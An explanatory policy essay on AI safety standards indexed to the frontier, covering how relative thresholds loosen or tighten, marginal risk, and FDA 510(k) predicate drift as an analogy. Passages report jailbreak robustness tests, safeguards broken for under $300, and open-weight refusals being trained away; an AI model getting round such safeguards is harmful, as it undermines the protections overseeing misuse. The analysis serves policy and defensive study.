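# AI safety standards set relative to the most capable models: which way they move and whether they can tighten

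## What a frontier-indexed standard is

Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) usually limit how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to add protections or hold it back. The limit can be fixed, such as a maximum amount of help a model may give a novice with building a weapon, or relative, such as no more help than the models already available give. The two can have the same effect on the day a regulator adopts them. Suppose testers score such help from 0 to 100 and the best available model scores 20. A fixed cap of 20 and a relative cap at the level of the best available model then allow the same models. If a developer beyond the regulator's reach releases a model that scores 35, the fixed cap stays at 20, but the relative cap rises to 35 without any change to its wording.

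The stated cap is a fixed standard, meaning its threshold doesn't depend on what other models or companies do. The comparative cap is a frontier-indexed standard, which sets its threshold by comparison with the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given time). The threshold therefore changes when those models do.

Such rules can also tighten. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that developers of advanced models might have to adopt "state-of-the-art alignment techniques", meaning the best current methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. That requirement becomes more demanding as the methods improve. Whether a rule loosens or tightens seems to depend on whether it compares dangerous abilities or protective measures.

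A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, or protecting its weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. If the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.0% without a model and 1.2% with it, the absolute risk is 1.2% and the model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

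OpenAI applied a fixed standard in August 2026. Its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, includes a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and extended monitoring to all of the model's uses as an agent. The threshold would have applied to Astra in the same way if a rival had already released a model with the same skills. However, the 2025 version of the framework allowed OpenAI to adjust the safeguards in some circumstances when a competitor's were weaker.

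### The five parts

Someone drafting an indexed standard has to settle five things. The quantity measured is what testers compare: a capability, a risk, or the strength of a safeguard. The reference set is the group of models, products or companies used to set the baseline. The margin is how far above or below the baseline a model may be. The update rule determines when and how the baseline changes. The consequence of crossing the threshold may be anything from extra testing to a halt.

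The "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition: a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The quantity measured is help to people with basic technical training, and the reference set is the tools of 2021. The margin is "meaningful", which leaves much to the testers' judgment. There is no update rule, so the baseline stays at 2021. The consequence of reaching the threshold is a set of security controls and, for release outside the company, safeguards against misuse.

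OpenAI's threshold measures marginal risk against a frozen baseline, one with a fixed date, so a powerful model that a rival releases in 2026 doesn't change it. Changing only the update rule would make the threshold behave very differently. Microsoft's framework of February 2025, as Williams and colleagues quote it, uses a moving baseline. It considers the help a model gives beyond "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models" (models whose weights anyone can download). That a rule is comparative is therefore weak evidence about whether it will drift, that is, change cumulatively through steps that each satisfied the rule. A better first check is whether the baseline has a date.

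### The three places an index can sit

An index can determine which models a rule covers, how much risk it tolerates, or which safeguards it requires. These uses are easy to confuse because the word "frontier" often appears in all three.

A standard can use the frontier to decide which models it covers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky domains "approach or match the current frontier". The aim is to concentrate attention on the releases that matter most and avoid burdening everyone else. As a result, a model can drop out of scope without changing, because newer models have overtaken it.

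Meta's February 2025 framework indexed the risk it would tolerate, rating a model "critical" only if a given threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies each offer a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so the literal reading may be too harsh.

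The third place a standard can make this comparison is in the safeguards it requires. Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind may adjust the recommended security for a model that lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Stealing such a model would presumably gain a thief little, since a similar one could be downloaded.

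| Part | Coverage: Tse and colleagues | Tolerated risk: Meta | Safeguards: Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Capability in risky domains | Whether a catastrophic scenario needs this model | Capability |
| Reference set | The current frontier | Everything else that could enable the scenario, including other frontier models | Publicly available models with weaker security |
| Margin | "Approach or match" | None: the model must be indispensable | "Meaningfully different" |
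| Update rule | Moves with the frontier | Moves with whatever is available | Moves with public models, at the company's discretion |
| Consequence | The framework applies | Meta rates the model "critical" | The company may change the security level |

A single document can combine several indexes with fixed limits. Tse and colleagues also scale their precautions to how a release compares with the best closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private. They recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for releases beyond that level, standardised evaluation for releases level with it, and something lighter for releases well below it. They also adopt "red lines", outcomes they consider unacceptable in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and recommend suspending any release that crosses one. The red lines could stay in place even as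 the precautions for a given level of capability become lighter.

### What a model can be compared with

Williams and colleagues list four baselines for a new model:

- Human performance on the same tasks.
- The world at an earlier date, for instance the models available in 2023.
- The company's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute used this comparison in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
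- A competitor's model.

The same model can look harmless beside a rival's release from last month and alarming beside the models of 2023, so the choice of baseline often decides the result. Rule-writers also mix types of baseline. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The date matters because AI tools make people more productive, so an undated human baseline would rise with the tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar test for novel chemical and biological weapons, based on whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. The policy gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise".

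A baseline need not involve AI. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early comparison of company policy with UK government guidance, pointed out that one of Anthropic's tentative thresholds required the risk of misuse with AI to be roughly equal to the risk without it. A baseline can also be hypothetical. For example, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights might compare doing so with offering the same model only through a service it controls.

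### How "frontier" and "marginal risk" entered AI policy

Early definitions of frontier AI still shape current drafting. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined it as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They used comparison with the state of the art to find candidates, because nobody could reliably predict which models would turn out to be dangerous. They called the result "a dynamic category". In a footnote, they quoted an earlier definition that was itself relative, covering models that were near or above the average capability of the most capable existing models and differed from them in some important respect.

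The UK government then put the comparison into the definition of frontier AI. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting the government hosted at Bletchley Park, described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the same summit, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

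"Today's" could mean October 2023, in which case the definition covers a large share of the general-purpose models released since, or the day someone applies the definition, in which case it covers only a few. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has nearly the same definition without "today's", citing the commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The omission favours the reading in which the date moves, but does not quite settle the matter.

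The idea of marginal risk came out of the argument over open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, traces it to a December 2023 policy brief, which invited practitioners to consider the risk of open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences against it, presents evidence of the risk open models add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the seven had incomplete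 analyses.

They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could tune open models to depict a specific person. The judgment on software concerned the models of early 2024, and OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows how far cyber capabilities have advanced since. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences evolved.

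They also cautioned that the procedure was not a complete method for deciding on releases, partly because it could not weigh added risk against added benefit. Companies have since given the idea a larger role. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues.

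### Why rule-writers index at all

One reason is that absolute risk is very hard to measure. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* notes that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists, so each developer sets its own. Aviation does have a standard, set by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit, gives this example and reports that participants doubted AI could have a similar number soon, because the systems are new, keep changing, and have few past incidents to count. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest US developers. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier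 AI are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that do exist often come from consulting experts.

Testers can compare two models by giving them the same tasks and seeing which one helps more, without knowing how likely a catastrophe is with either. I think this is a good argument for comparing models, but it doesn't by itself support a moving baseline, because testers could also use a fixed one, such as the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023.

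Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Anderljung and colleagues considered regulating any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. This is a convenient test because developers can calculate the figure before training. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. One remedy they discussed was to lower the threshold by formula as newer models do better on standard tests, much as US law adjusts many sums of money for inflation. This would bring smaller training runs under the rule. Another was to regulate only models more capable than those already shown to be safe, which would instead shrink the regulated group as evidence of safety accumulated. The second remedy is also difficult to apply, because a developer cannot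 easily tell in advance whether a planned model will outperform an older one.

The most contested reason is that restricting what people can freely get elsewhere may not protect anyone. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model duplicates an existing risk if it only repeats biological information available on Wikipedia. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to competition between developers. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that static standards could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals accept weaker safeguards.

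This argument supports a moving baseline only for some harms. It works best where an attacker knows about the other model and can easily switch to it. It works badly for harms such as dangerous health advice, which, as Williams and colleagues point out, are likely to grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. Even where the argument works for a single release, it may fail for a series, because small increases can compound, as both the Frontier Model Forum and Tse and colleagues warn. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe add one point in total, yet each would pass a rule that allowed an increase of 0.1 points over the previous release.

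## Working out which way a standard will move

The loosening in that example follows from simple arithmetic, and the same arithmetic shows when a standard will tighten. The threshold of an indexed standard is a baseline plus a margin:

T(t) = F(t) + m(t)

Here T is the threshold at time t, F is the score of the baseline at that time, and m is the margin. Over any period, the threshold changes by the change in the baseline plus the change in the margin:

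ΔT = ΔF + Δm

If the margin stays fixed, Δm is zero and the threshold moves exactly as far as the baseline. In the earlier example, where the best available model's score rose from 20 to 35, a cap with a margin of 5 would have risen from 25 to 40. A smaller fixed margin makes the rule stricter at any given time but doesn't change which way the threshold moves.

Whether a higher threshold makes a rule stricter depends on what F measures. In a hazard-indexed rule, F measures something that is worse when higher, such as how much a model helps with building a weapon. The threshold is a ceiling, so raising it loosens the rule. In a safeguard-indexed rule, F measures something that is better when higher, such as the hours an expert needs to get past a model's protections. The threshold is then a floor, and raising it tightens the rule.

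| What F measures | If F rises | If F falls |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard (T is a ceiling) | The rule loosens | The rule tightens |
| Protection (T is a floor) | The rule tightens | The rule loosens |

So hazard-indexed rules loosen and safeguard-indexed rules tighten only while both hazard and protection are rising. Protection could fall, for instance, if OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, as its 2025 framework allows. OpenAI would then have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", as quoted by Williams and colleagues. This condition sets a floor equal to the rival's protection (F) plus a positive margin. If the rival's protection drops from 30 to 10 and the margin is 5, the floor drops from 35 to 15. Other conditions in the clause may stop OpenAI from going that low, but this one would not.

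A margin can also be a percentage of the baseline, so that T = (1 + r)F. The standard still moves in the same direction, but the permitted gap widens as F grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Which way the baselines are moving

Dangerous capabilities are rising quickly, at least in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the longest tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that length doubled roughly every eight months for cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,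 significantly outperformed that trend. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built for testing attacks. If a rule capped each new model at the task length of the best existing one, the cap would grow almost threefold in a year with an eight-month doubling time and almost sixfold with a 4.7-month one.

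Protection has also improved, but unevenly. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one. Protection improved much less for some other systems, other kinds of misuse and open-weight models.

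AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The strength of safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

A rule-writer who wants the requirement to follow the best protection has to pick the reference models by their protection. A rule might instead require protections "equal to those of the most capable models", on the assumption that these are also the safest. If a more capable but poorly defended model is then released, F falls and the requirement loosens.

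### Highest ever, or highest still available

When the reference set contains several models, the rule also needs a statistic to combine their scores into one number. A hazard-indexed rule could use the highest score of any model ever released, which can never fall because new releases can only raise it or leave it unchanged. AISI draws many of its capability charts this way, with a line for the best model so far. The rule could instead use the highest score among models that people can still obtain, which can fall if developers withdraw models. Microsoft's phrase "currently available" suggests this second statistic.

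Withdrawal works only for closed models. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a provider can quickly make a closed model unavailable because users reach it through an interface the provider controls. Published weights stay available, so the highest available score can't fall below the highest score among open-weight models, which never falls. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 and the best open-weight model scores 45. If every closed developer withdrew its models, a ceiling with no margin would fall to 45. After the release of an open-weight model that scored 52, the ceiling could never fall below 52.

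Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier for this limit to matter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before it. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If closed developers had withdrawn all their models that July, the cyber baseline would have gone back by less than a year. The level it could fall to soon rose again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes government tests in which a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2.

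AISI cautions against extending its cyber results to other fields, but the gap may be small in biology too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model in a test of practical biological knowledge.

### Best, average or weakest safeguards

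For safeguards, the choice of statistic can reverse which way a rule moves. For example, four developers might have models that withstand an expert attacker for 1, 3, 20 and 40 hours. The table shows the level required at the start and after each of four separate events if a rule demands the best, the average or the weakest protection on the market.

| Event | Best | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
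| Starting point | 40 | 16 | 1 |
| The leader improves from 40 to 80 hours | 80 | 26 | 1 |
| The weakest developer improves from 1 to 5 hours | 40 | 17 | 3 |
| A newcomer releases a model with no protection | 40 | 12.8 | 0 |
| The leader withdraws its model | 20 | 8 | 1 |

When a rule is tied to the best performer, the requirement rises for every company whenever that performer improves, as it has under some pollution and energy-efficiency rules. The requirement falls only if the leader withdraws its model or weakens its protections, and a rule-writer can prevent that by using the best level anyone has ever achieved. If the rule is tied to the average, every company's protections count, so a newcomer that releases a badly protected model can lower the requirement for all the others. If it is tied to the weakest performer, the leader's improvements have no effect. Williams and colleagues write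 that when companies lower their protections to match a rival's, the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry.

The differences between real developers are large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes identical tests of four frontier models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. A requirement to match the weakest of the four would therefore achieve very little. A requirement to match the average would be hard to calculate, because only a minimum is known for the cost of breaking a model whose safeguards held. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use. This standard is well above the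 level of the weakest performer and requires nothing untried, but it would rise over time only if FAR.AI updated it as defences improved.

Open-weight releases stop a weakest-safeguard baseline from rising, just as they stop a hazard baseline from falling. Anyone who holds the weights can train away a model's refusals with little compute and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot patch copies it doesn't control. If the reference set includes open-weight models, the weakest protection is probably close to zero and will stay there.

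### How small permitted steps add up

The ten small increases described earlier follow a general formula. If each release may exceed the previous one by at most d points of hazard, and the starting model scores h₀, the first release can score up to h₀ + d and the second up to h₀ + 2d. After n releases the limit is:

hₙ ≤ h₀ + n × d

Every release complied, and the rule doesn't limit the number of releases. If the starting score is 20 and each release may score 3 points higher than the last, the twelfth may score 56. If the rule instead froze the baseline at 20, the ceiling would stay at 23. A model scoring 26 would fail whether it came second or twelfth, and a regulator who wanted to allow 56 would have to change the rule openly. Medical-device clearance and some drug trials contain similar chains of comparison.

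The choice of reference models affects how fast the ceiling can rise. If a developer releases four models a year and may compare each only with its own previous one, its ceiling can rise by 12 points a year at 3 points a step. If five such developers release in turn and may each compare with the best model on the market, there are twenty steps a year and the ceiling can rise by 60 points.

Percentage margins compound. From a score of 20, a 10% margin and a fixed margin of 2 points both allow a first step to 22, but after twelve releases the percentage margin allows a score of about 63 and the fixed margin only 44. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", because investment and the number of yearly releases keep growing. The permitted hazard grows exponentially under a percentage margin even if releases come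 at a steady rate, but under a fixed margin it does so only if the number of releases also grows exponentially.

These figures are the most a rule permits, and developers may not go that far. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows what one step can look like. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with existing models before OpenAI published its weights. In outside tests of biological capability, versions tuned to be as dangerous as possible scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing, an open-weight model that was already available. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be minimal, and the comparison contributed to the decision to release. The next developer could then use gpt-oss as one of its comparison models. The baseline moved even during the study, because two other open-weight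 models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out too late for those tests.

OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little about an open-weight model after publishing it. Raman and colleagues argue from the same fact that open-weight releases in particular must not depend on comparison with earlier ones, since no one can undo a step that turns out to be too large. OpenAI's comparison is informative for a single release, but the formula supports Raman and colleagues' argument for a series of releases. OpenAI also used a check that doesn't drift, comparing gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the "High" threshold in its framework.

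Outsiders may find it hard to notice the accumulation, because to add up the steps they need to know which baseline each developer used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent in specifying whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when baselines shift, absolute risk may rise across the industry undetected.

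A frozen baseline makes the steps visible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no earlier risk to start from, so the method works differently for them. F is then zero in the formula, so the threshold equals the margin and the rule is in effect a fixed cap.

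Even a frozen baseline limits only the risk each model may add, so the total can still grow with the number of models. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second such model could double the risk. Measuring each developer's contribution relative to the others can leave out most of the total. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* argued that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. An example in the comments suggests the gap can be much wider. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and, if they do, a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to succeed in building one determines the outcome. The total risk is about 89% with all three developers and about 86% with two, so each adds only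 about 3 percentage points.

### When a hazard ceiling can come down

A hazard-indexed threshold tightens only if ΔF + Δm is negative. There are three ways for that to happen:

- The baseline recedes. This requires a statistic that can fall, as well as developers who withdraw models or defenders who make existing ones less dangerous. A withdrawal may not last, because the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, as AISI notes, and another developer may soon produce a substitute.
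- The margin shrinks faster than the baseline grows. If the baseline rises by 2 points a month and the margin starts at 10, the margin has to lose more than 2 points a month, so it reaches zero within five months. After that it has to become negative, meaning that new models must be less hazardous than the best one already available. If the margin stops at zero, the ceiling starts rising again.
- Someone resets the baseline. A regulator could replace "models now available" with "tools available in 2021", and the ceiling would drop at once. This takes a deliberate decision, probably against the wishes of developers whose current models would fail the new test.

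Neither progress in AI capabilities nor freezing the baseline brings about any of these by itself. Freezing the baseline sets ΔF to zero, which stops the loosening but leaves the ceiling where it was.

### What if defences improve as fast?

All this treats a higher capability ceiling as a higher tolerated risk, and that may be wrong. A model that can find a thousand software flaws does little damage if vendors have already fixed them. If society's defences improve as fast as the models, a rule could let capability rise for years while the danger stays the same. To allow for this, the equation needs another term:

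R(t) = F(t) + m(t) − D(t)

F is now the capability of the baseline model, D is the capability that outside defences neutralise, measured on the same scale, and R is the risk the rule tolerates. In the earlier example, the permitted score rose from 20 to 56. The tolerated risk stayed the same if defences neutralised an extra 36 points over that period, but rose by 16 if they neutralised only an extra 20.

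D may grow, because defenders can use the most capable closed models before attackers can get similar ones without safeguards. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and argues that strong protections on the leading models lengthen it. But in cybersecurity the buffer was only about 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, and it had been shrinking. Raman and colleagues add that developers can often patch software fairly quickly, while new physical defences against biological or chemical weapons tend to be harder, slower and more expensive to develop. They suggest drawing a firm line earlier for those weapons and taking a more adaptive approach to cyber risks.

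There is a further difficulty. Suppose testers measure the risk of both models after defences, and defences reduce both by the same amount. A new model with capability C₂ then passes if its risk is no more than m above that of an old model with capability C₁:

C₂ − D ≤ C₁ − D + m

D appears on both sides and cancels, leaving C₂ ≤ C₁ + m. The rule therefore permits the same increase in capability whether defences have improved a lot or not at all. The objection may show that a particular loosening did no harm, but it doesn't show that the rule would have prevented a harmful one. A rule-writer who wants to rely on defences has to measure them separately or limit the total risk that remains with them in place.

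The cancellation fails when defences work better against old models than new ones. If vendors fix every flaw that last year's model can find, that model becomes less dangerous even if its weights are public. The baseline for risk then falls although the baseline for capability does not, and a new model that finds flaws the vendors missed faces a stricter test. The test becomes stricter only if testers keep re-measuring old models against current defences instead of reusing the scores from their release.

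## Regimes where comparison with existing products let standards slip

Regulators in other fields have compared new products with existing ones for decades, long enough to show what can happen after many rounds of comparison. In the United States, a company can start selling a medical device by showing that it resembles an older one. Many drug trials test only whether a new drug is nearly as good as the current one. From the 1990s, the US government kept raising the performance limit for computer exports as faster machines became common abroad. Critics say standards slipped in all three regimes, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

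### Medical devices and "substantial equivalence"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Under the 1976 law that created the classes, the riskiest devices were supposed to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Nearly all devices take a lighter route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it.

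FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) sets out the test for comparing a new device with its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, a device that the FDA has moved out of the riskiest class, or a device that the FDA cleared through 510(k). Because of the last option, a 2005 device can be cleared by comparison with a 1995 device that was itself cleared by comparison with a 1985 device, and nobody has to compare the newest with the oldest.

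The margin is formally zero, because the new device has to be as safe as its predicate. But a comparison of designs and laboratory tests can miss faults that appear only after years in patients' bodies. Any loss of safety too small for the tests to detect has the same effect as the small permitted step in the drift formula. In some circumstances, a manufacturer may also cite several predicates, for example to combine features from two of them, so the new device may not closely resemble any single one.

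The manufacturer chooses the predicate, which brings the standard close to the weakest-performer baseline described earlier. By law, it can't choose a device that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded, but it can choose one that its maker recalled voluntarily, and most recalls are voluntary.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, traced the chain of devices leading to DePuy's ASR XL hip implant. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, 52 of them hip-socket components. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery at a high rate. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant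 needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

Someone reading a single application would not see such a history. The FDA cleared an earlier ASR implant in August 2005. Innolitics, which publishes FDA clearance records, lists three predicates for it, including DePuy's own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups.

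Metal-on-metal hips belonged to the riskiest class of device. The law let such devices use the 510(k) comparison route only until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required full approval. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for completing these decisions. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* reports that 19 types of high-risk device could still use the route in December 2012, 36 years after the law passed.

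Congress intended 510(k) as "a short-term expedient" while the FDA classified the devices already on sale, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. The Institute found that judging a new device equivalent to an existing one generally required no evidence that it was safe or effective. Its committee concluded that 510(k) lacked the legal basis to be a reliable safety screen and could not be turned into one, as Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reported. The committee recommended developing a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards, but the FDA still uses 510(k).

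The lack of evidence matters more when many later devices depend on the same predicate. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before the 1976 law, so the FDA's website had no information on their safety. For six others, the legally required summary was missing from the FDA's database. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without details and presented no clinical data.

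### What studies of recalled predicates found

Two studies in the January 2023 issue of JAMA, a medical journal, looked at whether a predicate's problems carry over to devices cleared by comparison with it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that were cleared through 510(k) and then had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The study identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

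Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall that matched controls had (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The 44% figure describes devices that had already failed, so it is weak evidence about devices in general. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers a much broader group, 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. About 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall, and only 0.8%, or roughly 280 devices, cited three or more. The probability of recall for those 280 was 9.3 percentage points higher than for devices that cited none, a large difference given the whole-sample average of 11.4%.

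Together, the studies are good evidence that devices based on faulty predicates tend to be faulty too, although some types of device may simply be more prone to recalls. They are weaker evidence of drift, because a fault can pass down a chain without getting worse, and neither study measured whether safety declines from one generation to the next. To measure that, researchers would need to compare failure rates at the start and end of many chains.

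*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (2021) used the similarity of the texts in FDA filings as a rough indicator and suggested that the standard for equivalence had not changed since 2003. Even with a constant standard, small differences between each device and the next could still add up over a chain of devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023), a case study of a surgical robot, notes that loose readings of "intended use" have led the FDA to clear heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. These changes in technology may make the new devices safer or more dangerous than the old.

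Defenders of 510(k) can point out that most devices cleared this way are never recalled. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that manufacturers recalled 197 of the 3,194 plastic-surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, and that only 11 had Class I recalls. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall.

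This doesn't mean that comparison is safer, because premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices, such as those that keep a patient alive, and more serious recalls are to be expected. Raw totals, in turn, make comparison look worse than it is, because most devices take the 510(k) route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012), a systematic review, cites a finding that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices. It is more telling that 13 of those 80 belonged to the high-risk class that was supposed to go through full approval.

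### The FDA's attempt to improve the baseline

In 2018, the FDA considered drawing attention to devices cleared on predicates more than ten years old, hoping to encourage manufacturers to compare their products with newer devices. It dropped the idea after public comments. Age alone is a poor guide to quality, since an old implant may have decades of data behind it, while a recent software device is likely to be better protected against hacking. The large JAMA study also supports this, as devices whose newest predicate was older were slightly less likely to be recalled.

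The FDA's draft guidance of September 2023 therefore recommends choosing a predicate by its record. Manufacturers should look for a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- continues to perform safely in use
- has no unresolved safety problems arising from its use or design
- has had no recall related to its design.

If no suitable predicate meets these conditions, the manufacturer should explain how the new device deals with the old one's known problems.

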